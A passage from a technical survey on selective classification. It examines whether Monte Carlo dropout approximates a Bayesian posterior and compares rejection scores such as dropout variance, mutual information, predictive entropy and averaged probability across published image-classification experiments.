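In the three-input example, rejecting input 2 first is the better choice only if its true error rate exceeds 0.45, three times what the passes imply. An error rate that high is implausible for an ordinary test image but quite possible for an unfamiliar one. If a photograph shows an animal that is not among the classes, every answer is wrong, so the true error rate is 1 however high the averaged probability is. A score that measures disagreement between passes can catch errors that averaged probability misses, provided the passes disagree on such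 images.

Disagreement is still not a good score by itself when the posterior is unreliable. Mutual information would rank input 1, on which the network is nearly guessing, level with input 3, on which it is right 95% of the time. A wrong posterior requires correcting the averaged probability by an amount that grows with disagreement, and that amount has to be estimated from labelled data.

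## Whether dropout and its alternatives approximate a Bayesian posterior

The argument for using averaged probability as a rejection score assumes that the passes are draws from the correct posterior. For MC dropout, that assumption depends on a derivation by Gal and Ghahramani. Most of its steps are sound, but the width of the resulting distribution depends on the dropout rate the user picks, and experiments with known answers show that it barely changes with where the training data lie. It is less clear how much this harms rejection, because a badly fitted posterior can still rank wrong answers below right ones.

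### From random masks to random weights

A Bayesian starts with a prior $P(W)$, a distribution over the weights $W$ that expresses beliefs before seeing any data. The labels $Y$ of the training inputs $X$ turn it into the posterior $P(W\mid X,Y)$. For a large network, nobody can compute the posterior exactly. Variational inference instead searches a simpler family of distributions for the member $q(W)$ with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from the posterior. The search relies on an identity:

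$$\log P(Y\mid X)=\underbrace{E_q[\log P(Y\mid X,W)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(W)\big)}_{\text{lower bound}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,P(W\mid X,Y)\big).$$

The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the bound lowers the last term by the same amount. The bound has two terms, neither of which requires knowing the posterior. The first rewards weights that fit the training labels, and the second penalises departures from the prior.

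Gal and Ghahramani show that ordinary dropout training approximately maximises a bound of this kind:

1. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero. If the matrix $M$ holds the trained weights of a layer, a random mask $z$ turns them into $W=M\,\mathrm{diag}(z)$, where each entry of $z$ is 0 with probability $p$. The masks therefore define a distribution $q(W)$, and training adjusts it by changing $M$.
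2. The first term of the bound is a sum over training examples, each averaged over all masks. Drawing one mask per example gives an unbiased estimate of this sum, which is the ordinary dropout training loss with its sign reversed.
3. Suppose the prior for every weight is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/l$. The second term then comes to roughly $\frac{(1-p)l^2}{2}\lVert M\rVert^2$ plus constants. This is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.
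4. At prediction time, each new mask draws new weights from $q$. The average of $T$ passes therefore estimates the prediction averaged over $q$.

For a classifier with $N$ training examples, and leaving out a similar penalty on the biases, the loss is

$$\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}-\log P(y_n\mid x_n,\widehat W_n)+\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N}\sum_i\lVert M_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\widehat W_n$ are the weights left by the mask for example $n$ and $i$ runs over the layers. Anyone who trains a classifier with dropout and weight decay already minimises a loss of this form. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly describes the procedure as proper variational inference at no extra cost.

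Gal and Ghahramani state their result for a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and a deep one feeds the output of each process into the next. A network with finitely many random units per layer approximates the deep Gaussian process, but later papers often treat the network itself as the Bayesian model.

### What the derivation assumes

The result applies to networks with dropout before every layer of weights. In a layer without dropout, $p=0$ and $q$ shrinks to a single point. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply dropout only at the last layer, so their method does not capture uncertainty about the image features.

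The masks switch weights between zero and their trained values. If $q$ sat exactly on these points, its divergence from the prior would be infinite, so the appendix assumes a very narrow Gaussian around each point instead. Gal and Ghahramani suggest a width of about $10^{-33}$, the rounding limit of high-precision computer numbers. The term that would have been infinite is then a large constant that doesn't affect training. The penalty in step 3 is also accurate only when the layers have many units.

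Finally, the weight decay has to match the rate and the amount of data. If the training loss contains the penalty $\lambda\lVert M\rVert^2$, then

$$\lambda=\frac{(1-p)\,l^2}{2N}.$$

For a network trained on 50,000 images with $p=0.5$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, the formula gives $l=10$, which corresponds to a prior with typical weights of around 0.1. With ten times as many images and the same $\lambda$, typical weights under the prior would be around 0.03. But a prior should not change with the amount of data, so anyone who takes the derivation literally has to divide the weight decay by ten. Practitioners who tune weight decay for accuracy are implicitly choosing a prior to suit the results.

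### An undefined divergence and a finite set of weights

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, object to the treatment of the narrow Gaussians. (Ghahramani also co-wrote the original derivation.) For a given $M$, the masks can produce only a finite number of weight settings, and $q$ puts all its probability on them. A continuous posterior gives any finite set zero probability. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between two such distributions is undefined, so the family has no closest member for training to find.

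Hron and colleagues also propose a repair, an objective they call the quasi-KL divergence. It can be reached by adding a little noise to the weights or by treating computer numbers as discrete. Both methods are special cases of a wider class of limits that all lead to the same objective. Dropout training therefore has a well-defined target, although it is not the usual divergence from the posterior. In a simple test, they approximated a Gaussian with one confined to fewer dimensions. The best approximation under the new objective matched the one given by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance.

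They are more critical of Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by Gaussian noise instead of switching them off. Its usual prior has infinite total probability and generally doesn't produce a valid posterior. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), an earlier version of their work, concludes that the Bayesian interpretation of the method is technically flawed. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation uses an ordinary Gaussian prior, so this criticism does not apply to it.

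*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) examined a regression model with ten weights and a formula for the exact posterior. Dropout turns one fitted weight vector into $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible settings, each with a different subset of the weights set to zero. None of them equalled the true weights. The divergence of the dropout distribution from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 3.2 for a Gaussian with independent weights and 0.84 for one that also models correlations between the weights.

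The infinite divergence cannot show whether dropout's averaged predictions are good or bad. A million draws from the exact posterior would also have an infinite divergence, because they too form a finite set, yet averaging over them would give excellent predictions.

Their point about the location of the 1,024 settings is stronger. The data determine only the ten fitted numbers, and the dropout procedure itself produces the pattern of copies around them. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest reading MC dropout as a different model, in which every weight has an on/off switch with its own prior. A Bayesian would use the data to update beliefs about the switches as well as the weights, but MC dropout keeps drawing the switches from their prior, at the rate the user chose before training.

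### The dropout rate and the amount of data

A short calculation shows what this means for the spread of the passes. Many implementations divide the surviving outputs by $1-p$, which keeps the average input to the next layer constant. A linear unit with weights $w_j$ and inputs $x_j$ then computes

$$y=\sum_j\frac{z_j}{1-p}\,w_jx_j.$$

Each $z_j$ has mean $1-p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, and the masks are independent. The mean of $y$ is therefore $\sum_j w_jx_j$, the output of the ordinary pass, and its variance is

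$$\mathrm{Var}(y)=\frac{p(1-p)}{(1-p)^2}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2.$$

The number of training examples does not appear in the variance formula, so it can affect the variance only by changing the weights, which stabilize as data accumulate. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so with the same weights the higher rate gives nine times the variance.

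Suppose 100 identical units, each with an output of 1, learn a quantity whose true value is 2 from measurements with a noise variance of 1. Training with dropout minimises the squared error plus the variance above. At a dropout rate of 0.5, the trained weights sum to 1.98 and the dropout variance is 0.039. With a flat prior, the posterior variance after $N$ measurements is $1/N$. The dropout variance therefore matches the posterior variance after about 25 measurements, but is too small before that and too large afterwards. At a rate of 0.1, the dropout variance is 0.0044, which matches the posterior variance after about 225 measurements. Adding more units would also reduce the dropout variance, although it would add no information about the quantity.

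Osband's workshop paper *Risk Versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016) is an early source for this objection. The variational derivation doesn't answer it, because training doesn't fit the dropout rate. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial that otherwise accepts the Bayesian interpretation, makes the same observation.

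One reply is to tune the rate on held-out data. In the example above, every reasonable number of measurements has a rate that gives the right spread. But *A Bayesian Neural Network based on Dropout Regulation* (2021) notes that most applications either set the rate arbitrarily, often to 0.5, or find it by a grid search.

Concrete Dropout (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) learns the dropout rate $p$ during training. Each entry in a standard dropout mask is either 0 or 1, so the loss on a given draw has no useful gradient with respect to $p$. Concrete Dropout replaces these entries with continuous values that lie mostly near 0 or 1 and change smoothly with $p$, so gradient descent can fit the rate along with the weights. The bound then includes the entropy of the masks, which pushes the rate towards 0.5. The data term usually pushes the rate down. Because the data term grows with $N$ and the entropy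 does not, the learned rate should fall as data accumulate.

This largely answers the objection about the amount of data, but it does not make the spread depend on where the data lie, because all the units in a layer have the same dropout rate for every input.

For rejection, how the variance differs between inputs matters more than its overall size. The factor $p/(1-p)$ is the same for every input, so changing it without changing the weights does not reorder the variances of a linear unit. The inputs differ in $\sum_j w_j^2x_j^2$, which is large when a few units make large contributions. Consider two inputs to a two-class network, both with log-odds of 3 for the first class, which is a probability of 0.95 without dropout. On one input, 100 units contribute 0.03 each to the log-odds, and averaging the probability over dropout masks at a rate of 0.5 leaves it at 0.95. On the other, three units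 contribute 1 each, and the average falls to 0.89.

Softmax response ranks the two inputs equally, while averaged probability rejects the second one first. Rejecting it first may well be right, since an answer that depends on three units could be fragile. But the calculation doesn't account for how many similar inputs the network has seen, which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to measure.

### Gaps in the training data

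The variance formula also shows why dropout can fail to signal a gap between two groups of training examples. In a network with one hidden layer, the outputs of the hidden units are $h_j(x)=\max(0,\,a_j\cdot x+b_j)$ if the network uses rectified linear units (ReLU), the most common kind. With dropout on these units and output weights $v_j$, the variance of the raw output is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j v_j^2\,h_j(x)^2.$$

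Each $h_j(x)^2$ is a convex function, meaning that its graph between two points never rises above the straight line that joins them. A sum of convex functions is also convex, so on a straight line between the two groups of training examples, the variance never exceeds the larger of its values at the two ends. If the variance is low at both groups, it must also be low everywhere between them.

Foong and colleagues proved this in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), along with a related limit for Gaussians with independent weights. Their evidence suggests that exact Bayesian inference in the same networks does not have the problem, so the approximation is probably the cause. They also proved that deeper networks can in principle produce almost any pattern of variance, so the convexity argument does not explain the failures of deep networks. In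 practice, however, variational training often failed to find such patterns, and similar failures occur.

### Gaussian alternatives

Other methods draw weights from a Gaussian around the trained values, and the data determine its width.

A mean-field variational network gives each weight its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and treats the weights as independent. Each training step draws every weight as $w=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, then adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ to raise the variational bound. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the method doubles the number of parameters and adds significant overhead to training and prediction. Each weight's $\sigma$ can shrink as data arrive, unlike the dropout rate.

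Treating weights as independent can also distort how inputs are ranked by uncertainty. If two weights each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the closest mean-field Gaussian gives each a variance of only 0.19. The true output variance is 3.8 for an input that adds the weights and 0.2 for one that subtracts one from the other, but the approximation gives 0.38 for both. It understates the first variance tenfold, nearly doubles the second, and ranks the two inputs equally even though their true variances differ by a factor of 19.

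The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network. It treats the trained weights as the peak of the posterior and fits a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature there. If the peak is sharp, small changes to the weights would fit the data much worse, so the variance is low. The full curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it impractical for large networks. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the usual compromise is to simplify the matrix or apply the method only to the last layer.

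In the two-class case, let $\phi_n$ be the features that the last layer receives for training example $n$, and let $s_n$ be the predicted probability. With a Gaussian prior of variance $1/\alpha$, the curvature is

$$H=\alpha I+\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n(1-s_n)\,\phi_n\phi_n^\top.$$

The log-odds for a new input with features $\phi$ have variance $v=\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi$. Every training example adds to $H$ and lowers the variance for inputs with similar features, so the spread depends on both the amount of data and its location, as it should in a posterior. The user must still choose $\alpha$. An example with a predicted probability of 0.99 adds only 4% as much curvature as a similar one at 0.5, so $\alpha$ can determine much of the spread in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly.

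SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to weights recorded during training. After the network has roughly converged, training continues with a learning rate high enough to keep the weights moving, and the program records them at intervals. The mean and covariance of these records define the Gaussian, and each pass draws a full set of weights from it. The covariance usually combines a separate variance for every weight with correlations estimated from the most recent records. The width of the Gaussian depends on how well nearby weights fit the data, but also on the size of the training steps, which the user sets.

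None of these Gaussians is guaranteed to resemble the posterior of a real network. The best available reference is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that converges on the exact posterior if it runs long enough. Gillis and Trappenberg report that researchers have used it, with a great deal of computation, to produce reference posteriors, and found that approximations requiring less computation often differ from them substantially.

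### How weight variance changes a two-class ranking

With a Gaussian over the last layer's weights, the log-odds for a given input follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $v$. A standard approximation gives the averaged probability of the first class without any sampling:

$$\bar p(1)\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

The approximation, known as the probit formula, replaces the logistic curve $\sigma$ with a cumulative normal curve that has the same slope at zero. The average of that curve over a normal distribution can be calculated exactly.

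The denominator is at least 1, so weight variance moves the probability towards 0.5. The probability never crosses 0.5, because dividing $m$ by a positive number does not change its sign. The system therefore makes the same errors as the ordinary network, and any difference in AURC between the two scores comes from the ranking alone. With three or more classes, the errors can differ, because the raw outputs for different classes can have different variances.

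If $v$ is the same for all inputs, the formula lowers every confidence but keeps the order of softmax response. The ranking changes only when the variance differs between inputs, as in this invented pair:

| Input | Mean log-odds $m$ | Variance $v$ | Softmax response | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| F | 1.5 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Softmax response gives E the higher confidence score, but averaged probability gives it the lower one, so E is rejected first. Reversing a twofold difference in log-odds took a twentyfold difference in variance. If all test inputs resemble the training data, their variances may be too similar to change the ranking much.

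The effect is larger far from the data. Multiplying all the features of input E by a million multiplies its log-odds by the same factor, and softmax response rounds to 1. The standard deviation of the log-odds grows by that factor too, so the averaged probability levels off at 0.74. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Kristiadi and colleagues (2020) with showing that Bayesian treatment of the last layer can fix the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data.

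### Tests against a known answer

In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) compared dropout with two established Bayesian methods, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network with weights sampled by a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They designed their own regression problems, in which the true function was a sine wave plus a random quadratic curve. Each training set had 15, 50 or 150 points, with a gap in the middle and noise of standard deviation 0.05 or 0.2. The dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15.

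Both references gave wider 95% intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but dropout's intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. More noise in the data widened them by about as much in the gap as elsewhere. Training from four different random starting points produced different fitted curves, with mean squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but the intervals had the same nearly constant width each time. The curves differed most where data were scarce, so pooling the predictions of separately trained dropout networks gave intervals more like those of the references.

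In a two-dimensional experiment closer to the problem of rejection, Djupskås and colleagues sampled training data only from outside a circle. The true surface had ripples inside the circle that were absent from the training data. They trained the Gaussian process on 500 points and the dropout network on 10,000 so that both fitted the sampled region about equally well. The network made large errors inside the circle, but its variance was no higher there than outside, so rejecting inputs by variance would not have removed those errors. The Gaussian process did have high variance inside the circle.

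These experiments used small regression problems and one fixed dropout rate. The Bayesian network also used a different kind of unit from the dropout network, so it was not sampling the posterior of the same model. Djupskås and colleagues call for more experiments before rejecting the method outright. A learned dropout rate might have changed the overall width of the intervals, but their failure to widen in the gap is a problem with their shape.

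Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested six classification methods on generated points in a plane. The two classes differ only in how far their points tend to lie from the centre, so the true class probability can be computed at every point. Four of the methods were neural, including dropout and an ensemble. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture, a flexible model of the data's density. They trained the methods on 250 to 10,000 points and kept the best of 20 training runs for each neural method.

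All six methods gave reasonably calibrated probabilities where the training data were dense. As the training set grew, the average spread on test data fell or stayed level for every method except evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output its own uncertainty. The methods differed far from the training data. Almost all training points lay within about 30 of the centre. At distances of 80 to 120 and of 700 to 1,000, the Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 with a large spread, while dropout and most of the other neural methods gave one class a probability near 1 with a spread near 0.

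This happens because a ReLU network becomes linear far from its training data, so its raw outputs grow without limit and the softmax gives one class a probability close to 1 on every forward pass. Changing the hyperparameters helped only in networks that had learned the task badly.

Whether such certainty is a fault depends on whether the networks' extrapolation happens to be correct. In the outer region of one of the two main datasets, their extreme probabilities matched the true ones almost perfectly. The Gaussian process was less accurate there because it kept its estimates closer to 0.5, and a system that relied on it could have abstained on points that were easy to classify. In an additional test, the two classes had identical distributions, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere, but far from the data dropout's probabilities varied greatly with the direction of the point and the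 network's settings.

Grefsrud and colleagues also found that the standard deviation of the class probability was roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$ for all six methods. If this proportionality were exact, ranking the inputs of a two-class problem by variance or by averaged probability would give the same order.

Both experiments test the size of an uncertainty estimate, but rejection depends only on how the estimates rank the inputs. In the probit formula, a variance that is wrong by the same amount on every input leaves the ranking unchanged if the true variance is constant. Even a poor probability estimate may not cause a classification error. Paplhám and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.55 to "cat" when the true probability is 0.9. Its expected log loss is 0.29 nats higher than that of the best prediction, but its zero-one loss is no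 higher, because it still answers "cat".

One comparison tested fourteen methods, including MC dropout, last-layer Laplace and SWAG, on images with many human labels. It ranked the methods by how well their epistemic scores identified images with high regret, the loss beyond that of the best possible predictor, and separately by how well the scores detected images unlike the training data.

On CIFAR-10H, the two rankings of methods had a correlation of 0.18 when the foreign images resembled the training data and 0.04 when they did not. Chance differences between training runs cannot explain these low correlations, since the regret rankings from two runs had a correlation of 0.93. A method whose spread grows away from the data scores well on the tests with gaps and distant points, but it may therefore be no better at finding avoidable loss on familiar images. The regret rankings also depended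 on the choice of loss, with correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44 between the rankings for different losses.

The best possible predictor in this study can be any function, including one the network cannot represent. Regret therefore includes some loss that no setting of the weights would remove, and even exact draws from the posterior over the weights would not measure that loss.

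## Experiments that change only the score

Only experiments can settle whether dropout passes are useful for rejection despite their flaws as a posterior. The cleanest experiments keep the classifier's answers fixed and change only the score that ranks them. In these experiments, the variance of dropout passes works about as well as softmax response on several small-image datasets but much worse on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Mutual information from dropout passes detects fewer errors than measures of total uncertainty. It is less clear which measure of total uncertainty is best, and the ImageNet results partly contradict the theory.

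### Why the predictions have to stay fixed

Averaging several passes produces a new classifier, which may make fewer errors than the ordinary pass. Suppose the ordinary pass gets 100 of 1,000 test images wrong and the average gets 90 wrong. If both systems reject images at random, the first has a selective risk of 10% at every coverage and the second has 9%. The AURC falls from 0.100 to 0.090 even though neither system has a useful score.

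Averaging can also make a good score look worse. If averaging corrects errors that were easy to detect, failure AUROC can fall while the system improves.

In *On the performance of uncertainty estimation methods for deep-learning based image classification* (2022), Cattelan and Silva argue that earlier comparisons between ensembles and single networks were unfair because the two made different predictions. They propose holding the predictions on the test set fixed and varying only the score. They also object to plots of accuracy against a confidence threshold, which don't show how many inputs pass the threshold. A system could improve its accuracy at a given threshold just by lowering all its confidences, without changing their order.

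Researchers can hold the ordinary pass's answers fixed to test whether the extra passes help find mistakes in them. They can instead hold the averaged answers fixed to test which score formula makes the best use of the passes.

### Dropout variance against softmax response

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv trained VGG-16, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They took its answers from the ordinary pass and ranked them by softmax response and by predicted-class variance, with dropout only in the last layer. The two risk-coverage curves were nearly identical on both CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax response and more than 20% with variance. Softmax response was also clearly better on ImageNet when an answer counted as right if the true class was among the network's top five.

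The large number of classes may explain the failure on ImageNet. Because variance cannot exceed $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, a top class with an averaged probability of 0.05 has a variance of at most 0.0475, the same limit as for an averaged probability of 0.95. An input can therefore get a low variance, and so a high confidence score, even when the network is close to guessing. This cannot happen with two classes, because the top class always has a probability of at least 0.5. This explanation holds only if very low top probabilities are much more common on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, where the curves matched.

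Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, repeated the comparison on three smaller datasets with a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes. The table shows selective risk in percent for CIFAR-10 and a two-class set of cat and dog photographs.

| Coverage | CIFAR-10, softmax response | CIFAR-10, dropout variance | Cats and dogs, softmax response | Cats and dogs, dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
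| 100% | 6.79 | 6.79 | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 95% | 4.55 | 4.58 | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| 90% | 2.89 | 2.92 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 85% | 1.78 | 1.82 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 80% | 1.05 | 1.08 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The error rates at full coverage are identical because the predictions are fixed. On CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, the difference of 0.03 points is about three errors in 9,000 answers. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the two scores' error rates never differed by more than 0.01 points.

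Variance did better on the cats and dogs at low coverage. The gap at 80% coverage is larger than the reported uncertainties of the two figures (0.05 and 0.02), but it is only about five errors in 4,000 answers. This is some evidence that variance can help on a two-class task.

The paper's main proposal, SelectiveNet, trains a network to classify and reject at the same time. It reached a risk of 2.43% on CIFAR-10 at 90% coverage, and this improvement is far larger than any difference between the two scores. But SelectiveNet also learns different predictions, so the improvement can't be attributed to better ranking alone.

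Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested dropout variance on a wider range of data: celebrity portraits, birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. They took the prediction from the ordinary pass and used $1/s$ as the confidence score, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the predicted class's probability over ten passes. This gives the same ranking as predicted-class variance. They set the dropout rate to 0.1, using the existing dropout layers in the text model and adding dropout to the final layer of the image models.

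Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell, but dropout variance did slightly worse than softmax response. The difference was clearest in the groups where the classifier was least accurate. In the bird dataset, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Rejecting by dropout variance lowered accuracy on the worst group in that dataset more than rejecting by softmax response did. On the X-rays, dropout variance improved the worst group's accuracy much less than softmax response did.

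Epistemic uncertainty should be high for a group with so few training examples, so a good measure of it should have an advantage there. The lack of an advantage fits the earlier calculation that dropout variance does not directly reflect the number of similar training examples. But the study did not vary the dropout rate or the layers with dropout, so another configuration might do better.

Ten passes also give a noisy estimate of variance. If the outputs of the passes are normally distributed, the estimate has a relative standard error of about 47%, compared with 14% for 100 passes. This noise can change how inputs are ranked and may account for some of the deficit that Jones and colleagues found. It is less likely to explain the SelectiveNet results, where 100 passes still gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

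### Ranking the averaged predictions

Cattelan and Silva tested two larger networks, ResNet-50 and WideResNet 28-10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained each network from scratch, ran ten dropout passes per image and used the average as the prediction. They then ranked the same predictions by averaged probability, predictive entropy, mutual information, softmax variance and predicted-class variance. (They call the averaged probability "softmax response" because they apply the same formula to the averaged output.)

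Averaged probability was as good as or better than mutual information and the two variances over much of the risk-coverage curve. The pattern was similar in ensembles of four separately trained networks. On CIFAR-10, where the ensembles made few errors, the scores that measure disagreement all performed similarly. On CIFAR-100, averaged probability was the best choice. The results appear only as curves, so the gaps are hard to measure, but their direction matches the theory.

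Cattelan and Silva conclude that the Bayesian interpretation of MC dropout is not fundamental to selective classification. They reason that it would naturally lead to measuring uncertainty by variance. But a Bayesian who wants to avoid errors would use the averaged probability. Their result is therefore evidence against using variance as a rejection score, but not against the Bayesian argument for averaging.

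They also compare the dropout system with an ordinary network whose predictions are ranked by softmax response. Accuracy differed little at full coverage, but the dropout system was better at rejecting wrong answers, especially with WideResNet. They take this as a sign that averaging gives more reliable probabilities. This comparison is weaker evidence than their other results because the two systems can make different errors even when their accuracy is almost equal.

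### When the passes come from different sources

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) used both the ordinary and the averaged predictions. It also applied the same formulas to ten samples from MC dropout, a Laplace approximation of the last layer, and an ensemble of separately trained networks. The classifier was a ResNet-18, and the datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet.

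The table shows their results with the predictions of a single network held fixed. For MC dropout, these predictions come from the ordinary pass. Each figure is the area under the accuracy-retention curve, which is the average accuracy in percent as coverage falls from 100% to 50%. Higher is better, and each figure is averaged over four datasets and five training runs.

| Score | MC dropout | Laplace | Ensemble |
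|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the single network's output | 86.97 | 87.53 | 87.50 |
| Predictive entropy | 86.56 | 87.15 | 88.12 |
| Expected entropy | 86.53 | 87.03 | 87.95 |
| Mutual information | 85.40 | 86.54 | 88.12 |
| Random order | 78.75 | 79.72 | 79.67 |

With dropout, the network's own entropy was better for detecting its mistakes than any of the three scores computed from the passes. The differences are small but clear, since the standard deviations in the dropout column are below 0.1. With the ensemble, all three scores were better than the network's own entropy, and mutual information did as well as predictive entropy. The formulas are the same in both columns, so mutual information probably did worse with dropout because of the dropout passes.

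One possible reason is that each dropout pass uses a damaged version of the network. Predictions from a randomly chosen pass were about 76.4% accurate, compared with 78.8% for the ordinary pass. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest that dropout and the Laplace approximation, which both sample near one trained solution, do not provide good samples on some of the datasets.

The passes did help when combined with the ordinary output $p_0$. The best score for dropout was the cross-entropy

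$$-\sum_c p_0(c)\log\bar p(c)=H[p_0]+\sum_c p_0(c)\log\frac{p_0(c)}{\bar p(c)},$$

which reached 87.15. The first term on the right is the ordinary pass's entropy, and the second grows as the average moves away from the ordinary pass.

In a two-class problem, an input with an ordinary probability of 0.95 gets a cross-entropy of 0.199 if the passes also average 0.95, and 0.249 if they average 0.85. An input with 0.85 for both gets 0.423. In this example, the passes adjust the ranking, but the ordinary probability affects the score more. The gain over the ordinary entropy is 0.18 points, which is small for ten extra passes.

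The order was similar with the averaged dropout predictions held fixed instead. The same cross-entropy reached 87.42, the ordinary pass's entropy 87.24, predictive entropy 86.97 and mutual information 85.77. A random order gave 79.30, so mutual information's improvement over random was about 16% smaller than predictive entropy's. None of these scores is the largest class probability, so the experiment does not directly compare averaged probability with softmax response.

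In the 2025 conference version, Schweighofer and colleagues note that researchers do not universally agree on how to measure predictive uncertainty. In their experiments, the best measure depended on the source of the samples and on which model made the prediction, which helps explain the lack of agreement. In the dropout results, however, mutual information was consistently worse than predictive entropy.

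### Three measures of total uncertainty

In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) present a Python package for estimating uncertainty and use it to compare three measures of total uncertainty: predictive entropy, one minus the averaged probability, and the Brier measure $1-\sum_c\bar p(c)^2$. For each method, they changed only the measure, keeping the same trained models, random seeds and test images.

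On CIFAR-10 with MC dropout, the AURC values (multiplied by 100; lower is better) were 1.04 for entropy, 1.07 for averaged probability and 1.00 for the Brier measure. Those differences are within the variation between training runs. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the choice mattered more:

| Source of the predictions | Predictive entropy | Averaged probability | Brier measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 7.95 | 8.50 | 7.93 |
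| Bayesian neural network | 7.02 | 8.00 | 7.05 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 6.55 | 6.76 | 6.49 |
| Laplace approximation | 8.43 | 7.77 | 7.89 |
| Ensemble with shared layers | 9.80 | 7.52 | 7.71 |

The measures differ more on ImageNet than Hofman and colleagues suggest when they describe them as nearly interchangeable on both datasets. With dropout, averaged probability has an AURC about 7% higher than predictive entropy, a gap roughly ten times the standard deviation between runs. Dropout also beats Laplace when predictions are ranked by entropy but loses to it when they are ranked by averaged probability.

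The dropout result is surprising because averaged probability is the optimal score for avoiding errors when the posterior is correct. The theorem still holds, but the posterior appears to be incorrect here. For example, two ImageNet photographs might both have a top class with an averaged probability of 0.5. In the first, one other class has the remaining 0.5. In the second, 100 classes share it equally. If the probabilities are correct, the classifier is equally likely to misclassify either photograph. But their entropies are 0.69 and 3.00, so predictive entropy rejects the second much sooner.

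Entropy can therefore beat averaged probability if the classifier errs more often on images like the second photograph than its top probability implies. The Brier measure also ranks the second photograph as more uncertain, with 0.75 against 0.50, and it performed as well as entropy. To test this explanation, one could take labelled images with similar averaged probabilities and compare the error rates of those with high and low entropy.

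Ties from rounding in the softmax are a less likely cause, because the Brier measure loses precision near certainty in much the same way and its performance did not drop.

Laplace shows the opposite pattern, with entropy doing worse. Entropy adds contributions from all 1,000 classes, so noise in many small probabilities can affect it even when the largest probability is reliable. That may explain the result, although the experiment did not isolate the cause. Across the eight methods in the ImageNet test, averaged probability was the best of the three measures for three methods and the worst for five. The Brier measure was never more than 0.19 from the best, which makes it a reasonable choice when there is no labelled data for comparing scores.

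These results don't support mutual information, because all three measures depend only on the averaged probabilities, not on whether the passes agree. Entropy's advantage on ImageNet shows that the probabilities of the other classes can help to rank answers, but not that disagreement between passes adds anything.

### Combining the mean and the spread

A system can use the averaged probability and the disagreement together. Predictive entropy does this in one sense, because it is the sum of expected entropy and mutual information. In Schweighofer and colleagues' dropout experiment with averaged predictions, adding mutual information to expected entropy at equal weight raised the result only from 86.94 to 86.97. With the ensemble, it raised the result from 90.11 to 90.23.

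Yildirim, Ozer and Davulcu (2019), in *Leveraging Uncertainty in Deep Learning for Selective Classification*, instead learned separate limits for the mean and the spread. Let $\bar p$ be the averaged probability of the second class in a two-class problem, and let $s$ be its standard deviation over 100 dropout passes. Their rule is

$$\text{answer}=\begin{cases}\text{second class} & \text{if } \bar p>0.5+a_2 \text{ and } s<b_2\\ \text{first class} & \text{if } \bar p<0.5-a_1 \text{ and } s<b_1\\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

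Each class has its own limits, so the rule can allow for unequal class sizes. Yildirim and colleagues found the four limits $a_1,a_2,b_1,b_2$ by mixed-integer programming, an optimisation method for problems that include yes-or-no decisions. The program minimised the number of wrong answers on labelled data plus a small penalty for rejections, and capped how many inputs the rule could reject.

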